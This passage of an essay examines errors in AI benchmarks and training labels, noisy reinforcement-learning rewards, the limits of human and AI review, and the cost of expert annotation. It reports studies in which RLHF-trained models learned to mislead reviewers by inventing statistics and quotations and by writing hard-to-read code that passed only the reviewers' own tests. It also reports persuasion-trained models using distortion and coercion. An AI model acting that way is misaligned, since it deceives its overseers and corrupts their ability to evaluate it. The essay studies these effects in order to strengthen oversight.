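Other mistakes come from copying. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports errors from GSM8K in newer tests built on it, sometimes in many variants of the same question. Truong and colleagues found multiple-choice questions that had lost their correct option when someone cut the options from five to four. They also found a Thai exam in which scanning software had apparently misread the numeral seven as three.

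Attempts to improve a test can also add errors. MMLU-Pro made an older test harder by adding model-written options that were meant to be wrong, but *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that some questions ended up with more than one correct option. *BenchMarker* also surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets, of which 23% reported no quality control. Humanity's Last Exam did have expert reviewers, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

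### How choosing hard questions collects wrong answers

Ríos attributes the high error rate mainly to how the organisers chose questions. They wanted a test that the models of the time would fail, so they kept questions that models got wrong. This also favoured questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers one of those correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose that experts write 1,000 questions and 50 of them (5%) have wrong reference answers. A model answers 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly and never matches a wrong reference answer. It then fails 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. If the organisers keep only these 240 questions, 21% of their test is faulty. In general, if *e* is the original error rate and *a* is the model's accuracy on sound questions, the faulty share of the failed questions is

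$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

The better the model is, the worse the selected test becomes:

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions failed | Faulty questions failed | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | 51% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

The effect is a little weaker if models sometimes match wrong reference answers. If the model in the example matched a fifth of them, 17% instead of 21% of the selected questions would be faulty.

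The physics questions went through this selection twice, first when the organisers tried them on older models and again when the auditors looked only at GPT-5.6-Sol's failures. In the example, suppose a stronger model later correctly answers 80% of the 190 remaining sound questions. It fails the other 38 and all 50 faulty ones, so 57% of its failures are on faulty questions, even though the experts made mistakes in only 5% of the original set.

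The audit's 86 faulty questions out of 98 are therefore weak evidence of how careful the question writers were. They make up 43% of the 202 physics questions, and there may be more among those the model passed. If the model is 80% accurate, as in the example, an original error rate of about 13% would be enough to produce a test that is 43% faulty. That is still a lot of mistakes, but the rate is far below the 88% found in the audit.

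A developer who chooses hard training questions in the same way will also collect wrong reference answers. It therefore makes sense to have experts check the answers after this selection, when there are fewer to check and a larger share of them are wrong.

### Using statistics to find suspect questions

Large tests have thousands of questions, so it helps to know which ones to recheck. Truong and colleagues use the pattern of right and wrong answers from many models to find questions that may have errors. They assume that a model's total score fairly summarizes its ability, so strong models should do at least as well as weak ones on each question, apart from chance.

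Suppose five models have total scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. On an ordinary question, the top three are right and the bottom two are wrong, so the correlation between total score and success on this question is +0.87. On another question, only the bottom two match the reference answer, and the correlation is −0.87. The reference answer to that second question is probably wrong, though the two weakest models may have answered correctly where the stronger ones failed.

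For each of nine tests, Truong and colleagues measured how well models' results on each question correlate with their results on all the others, then gave experts the 50 most suspicious questions. On the test where the method worked best, 84% of these were faulty. The experts also found 16 faulty questions in GSM8K that the earlier revision had missed. The method needs a varied group of models, and the researchers recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations.

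Two measures describe how well such a method works. Precision is the share of flagged questions that are really faulty, and recall is the share of all faulty questions that the method flags. There is usually a trade-off between them, as a small example from Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, shows. They replaced the wrong options in multiple-choice questions with the names of cities, which should make the right option obvious, and flagged questions that models still got wrong. They then tried adding the questions that an AI classifier found unclear. Experts had already checked 373 of the questions and found nine faulty:

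| Method | Flagged | Really faulty | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City names | 2 | 2 | 100% | 22% |
| City names or AI classifier | 11 | 4 | 36% | 44% |

With the wider method, experts would review 11 questions to find four faulty ones and would miss the other five. These figures are rough because there are only nine faulty questions, but both methods beat random checking, which would find about one faulty question in every 41 checked.

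Land and Bikel worked on a much larger scale, with 114 models and about 21,000 questions. For each question they fit a curve to the chance that a model of ability θ gives the reference answer:

$$P(\text{match}) = c + (d-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the chance of matching the reference answer changes with ability, and *c* and *d* are that chance for very weak and very strong models. They fit the curve once with *d* = 1, so that the strongest models always match the reference answer, and once with *d* = 0, so that they never do. If the second curve fits better, the question is suspect.

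Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong labels. The method flagged 874 questions in all, and 81% of these were either mislabelled or had no single right answer, compared with 3% of the rest. But the rest numbered more than 18,000, so the method missed over 500 faulty questions and its recall was only about 56%.

These figures depend on the verdicts of GPT-5.4, which combined the assessments of several strong models, and not on a full human review. Strong models can share a mistake. If they all choose the same tempting wrong option while weak models guess at random, the pattern looks exactly like the one a wrong reference answer produces. Land and Bikel therefore treat their list as a queue for review and don't change the answers automatically. It is even harder to catch a wrong reference answer that the strong models also give, because nothing in the pattern looks unusual.

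Known faulty questions can help detect whether a model has been trained on a test's labels. In the study, Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with the suspect labels on preference tests 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the tests' labels, or data derived from them, during training.

### What wrong answers do as training rewards

A wrong reference answer in a test only misleads people about a model, but in reinforcement learning it can change the model, because training rewards answers that match the wrong one.

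The harm from a wrong reference answer depends on whether the model would have made the same mistake. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a question whose reference answer is wrong. If none matches the reference, all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. If four match, those four get an advantage of about +1.7 and the others, including any correct ones, get about −0.6, so training pushes the model towards a mistake it was already inclined to make.

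Some experiments in 2025 suggested that wrong rewards hardly matter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the subject. In one of them, Lv and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right ones 0. The model's score on the standard MATH-500 test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

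*Rate or Fate?* (2026) offers an explanation. Let *J* be the chance that a right answer gets a reward minus the chance that a wrong one does. As long as *J* is above zero, errors in the rewards slow learning but don't stop it. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it comes to favor wrong answers. With 40% of rewards flipped, *J* is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the model should still learn, but slowly. With 50% flipped, *J* is zero, and Lv and colleagues did find that the model failed to learn. The theory is incomplete, though, because another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed with only 30% of rewards flipped, when *J* was 0.4.

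Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Qwen's training data may have included the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for more than half of MATH-500, while a Llama model could do so for about 4%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a gain on this test with this model is poor evidence that bad rewards are harmless.

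In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined another experiment by Shao and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost little performance when trained on its own supposedly wrong answers as reference answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the software had failed to recognise an equivalent form. A fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, an AI judge and human inspection removed 16.4% of the data.

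They then trained the same model on what remained. When all the reference answers were wrong, it scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than when they were correct, and no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in the required box. When 10% were wrong, it scored 1.5 points lower. The model received about two and a half times as much reward from the wrong answers as from correct ones, which makes sense because it had written the wrong answers itself. Five improved training methods did not make up for the loss in score.

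"Destructive" seems too strong for a loss of 1.5 points. Even the model trained only on wrong answers did better than the untrained model when each had one attempt at a problem. But with several attempts each, the share of problems it solved was up to 6.1 percentage points lower, so training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

Zhu and Kang found that using random whole numbers as reference answers in training left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, even though wrong answers that the model would never give should be almost harmless. One possible reason is that a rare chance match gets a very large advantage, about +3.9 if it is the only match among 16 answers.

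Their last experiment used real human mistakes in 600 items from BIRD, a dataset in which people had translated questions into database queries. One researcher corrected each item and another checked the correction, and they found errors in 372 (62%). Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original items than on the corrected ones. This is probably the best evidence on how annotators' errors affect models, although few datasets are as faulty as this one.

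Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the apparent contradictions disappear if you separate random errors from those that match the model's own mistakes. This seems right, because flipping the rewards for a question favours all wrong answers equally, while a wrong reference answer that the model is already likely to give reinforces the same mistake every time. Developers therefore can't predict the harm from the error rate alone.

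Experts can make either kind of error. A model is unlikely to answer −√2 for a ratio that can't be negative, so a question with that reference answer would mostly be wasted. A reference answer that gives Fujii's dose of granisetron is more dangerous, because the model was probably trained on the same papers the expert read. It would often give that dose, and rewarding the answer would make the model more confident in it.

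Software can't easily remove such errors. The usual corrections for noisy labels estimate how often annotators confuse one label with another, but *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that this doesn't work when there is no fixed set of possible answers. A correction designed for noisy rewards also failed in Zhu and Kang's experiments, even when they gave it the true error rates. The only remedy Gupta and Joshi found in the 58 studies for wrong reference answers was to check the answers again.

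## When reviewers cannot judge the answer

Checking an answer again helps only if the reviewer can tell whether it is right. A reviewer who didn't know the answer beforehand may still be able to do this, and their verdict then adds information. Few people could say offhand which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 does. Likewise, an anaesthetist who has forgotten the usual dose of granisetron can check an answer against the guideline it cites.

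Review fails when checking an answer is about as hard as solving the problem. The work may be too long to read in the time allowed or too specialised to follow, so the reviewer has to judge it by how convincing it looks. That judgment is no better than chance if right and wrong answers look equally convincing, and worse than chance if training has made wrong answers look more convincing.

### Approving wrong answers

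In an early experiment on this problem, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on imitations of human approval, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. The paper is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a story was right. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it.

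| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved, before | After | Verdicts mistaken, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training than before. In the first row, the reviewers ended up doing worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain this.

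Suppose that half of all answers are right and reviewers approve 80% of those. If they also approve 41% of the wrong answers, an approved answer is right 66% of the time. If they approve 65% of the wrong answers, that falls to 55%, so a developer learns very little from an approval.

The trained reading model invented statistics and quotations, and it argued consistently for wrong answers, whereas the earlier model had often contradicted itself. Reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues had rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. It learned to write programs that were hard to read but passed the reviewers' own tests. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was clearly laid out and reviewers easily found its mistake.

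### What later work found

A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the reading experiments. The training software had cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the right answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could score answers only on how plausible they sounded, and the model being trained could learn little except how to be persuasive.

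The critics repeated one of the two reading experiments with the full stories and a newer model, which they let reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher rewards no longer came with lower accuracy. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance without getting worse, so the cuts alone don't explain the original result. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain a model on the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problems.

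Wen and colleagues told the critics that they left the information out deliberately, because real reviewers can't read everything either. But their paper doesn't mention this and presents the training as standard practice. The critique makes it doubtful that ordinary training misleads people this much. It doesn't undermine the narrower finding that real people approved more wrong answers from models trained where nothing could check the truth, which is roughly the situation of a reviewer who is out of their depth.

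*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports similar results for models rewarded only for persuading a listener. The models learned to use distortion and coercion as shortcuts, and training could also make them worse at detecting fabricated claims. Telling a model about honest strategies, or training it on honest examples first, gave little lasting protection.

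Reviewers can also fail to notice when they are shown an answer they did not choose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then explain the choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Participants did not object in 91% of these cases, and some praised the rejected answer for details that only it contained. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then defended the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

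The test was somewhat artificial because the page displayed only one answer, and 40% of participants showed some awareness that something was wrong. It still suggests that a written justification is weak evidence that someone has assessed an answer. Real annotation platforms don't swap answers, so the 91% isn't an error rate for ordinary labels.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

A reviewer who knows the right answer can still misjudge the reasoning in a solution. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (September 2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues examined 237 step-by-step solutions that three leading models had written to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They first corrected the faulty reference answers they had found. Of the solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning, which marking by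 the final answer alone would have missed.

Most of those errors did little harm. Eight were in reasoning that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two undermined the argument. In one, the model had to say whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is added to the bridge. It correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity.

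Two cases in 237 is a low rate, and the models had no incentive to hide anything. Still, a student who copied the violin argument could easily get the next question wrong.

Reasoning is also much harder to review than answers. In a pilot with six annotators and 18 solutions, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% on which step went wrong first. The final labels combined physicists' verdicts with those of two AI models that had debated each solution. The lead author settled the disagreements, including those over 16 of the 24 solutions that reached the right answer but contained an error, so the breakdown above depends heavily on one person's judgement.

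### Annotators who ask a chatbot

A reviewer who can't judge an answer may ask a chatbot, in which case the developer has paid for a human opinion but received a model's. If the chatbot shares the trained model's mistakes, the review won't reveal them. The review may also look unusually reliable, because two annotators who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree, and methods like Dawid–Skene give more weight to annotators who agree.

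Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their training work. Internal rules ban ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). Neither report includes a figure for how often contractors use AI this way.

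The best measurement comes from a neighbouring field, online research. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) got 408 workers on the research platform Prolific to share their ChatGPT histories and work records. By comparing the two, they found AI help in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1%, with no detectable rise in over three years. About 68% of the workers had used AI help at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, about the same rate as for the rest. They approved all 60 assisted submissions where the instructions clearly banned AI.

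The true rate on Prolific could be higher, because the figure leaves out other chatbots, which most of these workers also used, or lower, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. For expert annotation I expect more than 1%, because AI help was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and writing a rubric is both. Having few annotators adds to the risk, because if one of ten specialists labeling a dataset relies on a chatbot, a tenth of the labels may come from a model.

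Platforms also differ widely. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk in mid-2025, with about 50 participants on each. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

### How well detection works

Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. None of the 150 Prolific participants admitted it, so admissions alone are a poor guide. Two human raters who read the answers did not suspect 11 of the people these rules flagged but suspected six others, and nobody knows whether the rules or the raters were right. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of responses were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

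Software that detects AI use from the text alone does badly when the user tries to avoid detection. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had AI agents imitate particular respondents throughout a survey. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest respondents, the best existing detectors caught 12.0% of the agents. A new method that uses patterns across all of a person's answers, such as suspiciously even lengths, caught 27.7%.

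At those rates, the new method would be nearly useless where AI use is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 submissions come from AI. The method would correctly flag about 28 of them and wrongly flag 495 human submissions, so only about one flag in 19 would be correct. Such errors also occur outside simulations. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) describes a survey with 128 responses in which a detector rated 12 as certainly AI-generated, though people had judged nine of those 12 legitimate.

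Fully automated agents are easier to stop. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents and 17% of AI agents passed a video-based check. But a person who watches the video and then asks a chatbot for the answers would also pass. Since a few workers account for most of the AI use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across many tasks, which should produce fewer false accusations than judging single answers.

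### AI critics and smaller steps

Developers can also use AI openly to help reviewers rather than replace them. An AI critic reads the work and points to possible errors, which the reviewer checks. OpenAI tested this on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

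The physics study measured more recently how well AI critics find errors, although no human reviewer used their output. Without the reference answer, the best of eight critics, Anthropic's Fable 5, flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and only 4% of the sound ones. Most were far worse, and one flagged nearly every solution. On average, the critics correctly identified the faulty step in only 26% of the faulty solutions.

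Giving the checkers the reference answer seemed to help a lot with solutions whose final answer was wrong, but they became no better at finding errors in solutions that reached the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven checkers each solution's own wrong answer as the reference. Fable 5 had flagged 83% of these solutions without a reference, but flagged 19% with the false one. In 98 of the 177 cases where a checker had previously found the exact faulty step, it now passed the solution. When given a false reference for a sound solution, the checkers mostly reported a nonexistent mistake in the reasoning to explain the mismatch.

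A critic should therefore see the work before it sees the reference answer. Otherwise, if the reference contains an expert's mistake, such as Fujii's dose, a critic that might have caught the mistake will accept it.

Another approach is to split the work into parts small enough to check. Yeadon and colleagues cite earlier research in which labels on each step trained models better than labels on the final answer. But false alarms add up across steps, so a reviewer who wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps will reject 18% of sound ten-step solutions. Reviewers who see only one part can also miss errors in how it relates to the rest. Someone shown only the violin model's step about amplitude might well have passed it, not knowing that the question asked about something else.

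### Letting models settle their disagreements

If two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and their arguments may show a reviewer where to look. In a debate, each model defends its answer and a judge picks the winner, but this rewards persuasion. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues instead told two models to find the exact point on which they differed, examine the evidence and revise their answers if the evidence warranted it. They tested this on 620 difficult questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at first.

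| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent opinions | 57.0% |
| Resolving the disagreement | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the stronger model | 64.6% |

The judges were small AI models, not people. Picking one of the two answers at random would have been right half the time, so debate gave these judges nothing. Resolving the disagreement did better, but the last row, which comes from the models' own accuracy, shows that ignoring the discussion would have worked slightly better still. (A developer would have to know which model was stronger.)

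The judge also contributed almost nothing, because the models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and the judge then accepted their answer nearly every time. More than a third of the final answers were wrong, mostly because both models had settled on the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap, and a human reviewer who takes agreement as a sign of truth could easily fall into it. With stronger judges, debate did better than the new method. That suggests the new method mainly suits reviewers who can't follow the arguments, but those reviewers also can't notice a false consensus.

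### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics has a better way to check work that is too long or too hard for people to review. A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a proof, both in a formal language, and checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Persuasive writing doesn't affect the result, and length hardly matters.

Suppose a model offers a solution to the invariant subspace problem, and a proof checker accepts a formal version of it. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Roughly, an operator is a rule for moving the points of a space, and the question is whether every such rule keeps some smaller flat part of the space within itself. To prove the answer is no, the model would have to construct an operator with no such part.

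The checker establishes that the formal statement is true, but not that it is the invariant subspace problem. The person or model translating the problem might have left out "infinite-dimensional". A one-dimensional space has no smaller subspace except zero, which doesn't count, so any operator on it would be a counterexample. The proof would take a few lines, and the checker would rightly accept it. Writing "Banach space" instead of "Hilbert space" would be harder to spot. The result would be a real theorem, but one mathematicians have known since the 1980s.

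A mathematician therefore still has to read the formal statement, the definitions behind it and any extra assumptions, and confirm that they match the meaning of the original question. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, and it is within the expert's ability. The saving is modest for a short proof but could be huge for one of several hundred pages.

The method doesn't extend to most of what experts review. A developer could prove that a program never recommends more than a certain dose of granisetron, but a doctor would have to choose the limit. Logic alone also can't prove that 1 mg prevents vomiting.

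### Are experts the weak link?

Some of this evidence suggests that people are becoming the weakest part of the process. Fable 5's verdicts on whether a physics solution contained an error matched the final labels about 85% of the time, roughly as often as pairs of annotators agreed with each other in the pilot. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that, in replications of 14 papers, language models agreed with the original human coders more than crowd workers did. The physics audit described earlier found far more faults in experts' questions than in the model's answers to the questions it had failed.

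The comparison with Fable 5 probably overstates the model's performance, because AI models that may share some of its mistakes helped produce the final labels. The comparison with crowd workers is weak evidence about experts. AI judges also have weaknesses. When Wu pressed models to abandon a judgement, the median model did so 91% of the time.

The opposing view is that experts remain the only source for matters no machine can test. We do seem to need experts to judge what a question means and which mistakes matter most, but they aren't the only source even there. If an anti-nausea drug can cause headaches, for example, whether to take that risk is largely the patient's decision, and finding out how often the drug works requires trials.

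I think the first view is right about judging answers but wrong about setting the criteria for them. An expert with ten minutes and no help is already a poor judge of a long technical argument, and a developer shouldn't treat that verdict as ground truth. Experts are still much harder to replace in deciding what a correct answer would have to show. If they state that before they see the model's work, a persuasive answer is less likely to change their minds.

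## What expert review costs and how to spend it

Experts may be hard to replace in deciding what a correct answer has to show, but their time is expensive and scarce. A developer who can pay for a few thousand hours of expert work has to choose how to use them.

### Advertised rates and actual pay

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the hourly rates that data companies advertise. On 4 December 2026, 3,988 open roles included an hourly rate. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the median advertised rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

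| Kind of work | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and finance (open to US residents) | $24 | $300 |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

The last four rows seem to include roles in other countries, which probably explains part of their spread. Recruiters sometimes offer more for particular skills. PYMNTS reports advertised rates of $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

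Actual earnings are harder to find out, but a high hourly rate doesn't mean a full-time income. Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each, which is less than an hour's work at $150. According to 凤凰网, about 30,000 people work through Mercor in a week, and some may not work every day. Averaged over the week, they earn about $930 each, or 19 hours' pay at $50 an hour.

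Some people also work hours that they don't record. Chris, a television writer, told the feature's reporter about working unpaid after going over the limit for a task, and switching off the time-tracking software while reading instructions. Someone who is paid for four hours at $50 an hour but works six earns about $33 an hour. Katya, the former journalist, earned $8 an hour less when she moved to a harder version of her first project.

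Researchers usually report pay more precisely. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026) describes a Microsoft study that paid finance professionals $15 for a 20- to 30-minute survey. That is $30 to $45 an hour, far below the highest advertised rates in finance.

### Total spending and the number of experts

Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for what AI developers spend on human data. The best figures cover one supplier, Mercor. They come from a Mercor financial document that the news site The Information described in July 2026, and 茄子 (2026) reports them in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million. About 91% of that, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

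Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. In June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year, so contractors would have received about $3.7 million a day, which is consistent with the $4 million a day reported in August. At that share, an expert who earns $150 an hour costs the developer about $225 an hour.

Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI sell similar work, so total spending in 2026 is probably several billion dollars. This is a rough estimate based on one company's accounts.

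Mercor's figure of 30,000 people a week is also the best available count of experts at work. Companies often advertise much larger numbers, which count people who have signed up. Mercor says its network has more than five million experts, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. If both numbers are right, fewer than 1% of those experts work in a given week. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, but adding such figures together would double-count anyone who has joined more than one platform.

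### Why nobody reads the whole corpus

Having people read a pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens once would cost about $37.5 billion at $50 an hour. At 0.75 words per token, the corpus contains 11.25 trillion words, which would take 45 billion minutes, or 750 million hours, to read at 250 words a minute. Mercor's 30,000 weekly contractors would need more than 12 years to finish, at 2,000 hours a year each. These estimates include no time for looking anything up or getting a second opinion.

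Suppose the developer wants 5,000 rubrics instead. If each takes a specialist four hours at $150 an hour, the set costs $3 million, or $4.5 million if the supplier keeps a third of the price. The same $3 million would pay reviewers at $50 an hour to read about 1.2 billion tokens, or one token in every 12,500.

A rubric can also be reused, while an expert who reads a web page has checked only that page. It therefore makes sense to filter the corpus with software and save experts' time for rubrics, test questions and small samples.

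### Limits that money doesn't remove

Higher pay can attract more lawyers to the work, but it can't quickly produce more specialists in a rare disease. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that AI laboratories and other businesses now draw on the same network of Mercor experts. Demand for the same specialists is therefore likely to grow. In a very small field, the person who checks a question may have trained with the person who wrote it, and the two may make the same mistakes.

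Experts also need time to reach agreement. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which two education experts labelled what tutors did in mathematics lessons, such as giving a hint or praising effort. Each week they labelled new remarks separately, met online to settle their differences, and revised a codebook of written definitions and examples for the labels. Over six months they agreed on 4,032 labels. Each expert estimated spending about 300 hours on the project. At $150 an hour, their combined time would cost $90,000, or about $22 a label. Doubling their pay wouldn't have halved the six months, because the same two people still had to reach agreement.

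Another problem is that secrecy could easily make the data worse. According to 凤凰网, contractors know their customer only as "the client", and even those who work out who it is aren't allowed to tell their colleagues. An anaesthetist who doesn't know whether a model will advise doctors or patients can't tell whether the ideal answer should give a dose of granisetron or suggest asking the hospital.

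Projects also stop without warning. Katya's first project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor said it was cancelled. On the next one, people stopped whatever they were doing when new tasks appeared, then rushed to finish before the work ran out. A developer who stops a project loses reviewers who have just learned its rules, and their replacements have to learn them from the beginning.

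Time limits can do even more damage. One retail expert had eight hours for each task at first, then five, then three and a half. She began asking chatbots how to make her questions harder, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Unrecorded overtime may also make the limits look realistic to managers, because the software shows tasks finished on time. These accounts come from interviews with more than 30 workers. Unhappy workers may have been more willing to talk, so the interviews don't show how common these problems are.

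虎嗅网's *AI数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry, describes how AI developers test whether the data they buy improves a model and blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess. The report also mentions claims that some suppliers sell synthetic data with an expert's endorsement. A developer who buys such data has no guarantee that the expert read much of it.

### When expertise makes a difference

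Some work doesn't need an expert. Donhauser and colleagues had crowd workers, students, a language model and an expert label the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. They trained models on each set of labels and tested the models on the 924 sentences that two experienced annotators had labelled.

The first task was to identify the topics in a sentence, such as food or service, and the opinion about each. The second also required marking the exact words that named the topic. The table gives F1 scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after fine-tuning. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 100.

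| Source of the training labels | Topic and opinion | Topic, opinion and exact words |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Language model | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 |

On the easier task, the expert's labels added at most 1.5 points. On the harder one, they added 6 points over the crowd workers' labels and 5 over the language model's. Three crowd workers cost £0.41 per sentence in total, while a language model on the developer's own computers would cost at most a quarter of a US cent. It's hard to justify paying for anything more expensive than the language model on the easier task.

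The expert's advantage may be partly due to earlier work. The expert was one doctoral student who had helped make the original dataset and started from its existing labels. The student accepted 1,333 labels, revised 92 and removed 10, changing about 7% of them. The review took several hours, which suggests that having an expert correct decent labels can be a good use of time.

The language model was by far the most consistent annotator. Agreement between its five runs was 97 on the easier task and 90 on the harder one, where the crowd workers scored 32. But its labels weren't the best training data for either task, since a model can repeat the same mistake in every run. Before paying experts to label a full dataset, a developer could have both experts and a model label a few hundred items to see how much difference the experts make.

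### Labelling a seed set and extending it

If experts do make a difference, they could label a small seed set and models could extend it. The largest published example is probably by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, who built training data for reward models. They started with 40 million public preference pairs, each consisting of a conversation and two possible replies, with a label for the better one. Most of these labels came from other models. The method worked like this:

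1. Annotators checked a small set of pairs, using search engines and language models but making the final decision themselves.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models, then tested it on the pairs that people had checked.
3. Software looked for unchecked pairs that resembled those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
4. Several language models labelled these new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples, and the researchers combined their votes.
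5. The process was repeated for eight rounds, with more human labels added along the way.

The search in step 3 focused on the reward model's weaknesses. If the model gave the right choice a probability *p* of more than 50%, the software retrieved 8 × (1 − *p*) similar pairs, rounded up, so it retrieved one pair when *p* was 0.9 and four when *p* was 0.6. If the model chose wrong, the software always retrieved eight.

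This stage produced about a million pairs, and humans labelled no more pairs after it. The language models and two reward models, one of them trained only on human-checked pairs, checked the remaining tens of millions. In the end, 26 million pairs passed.

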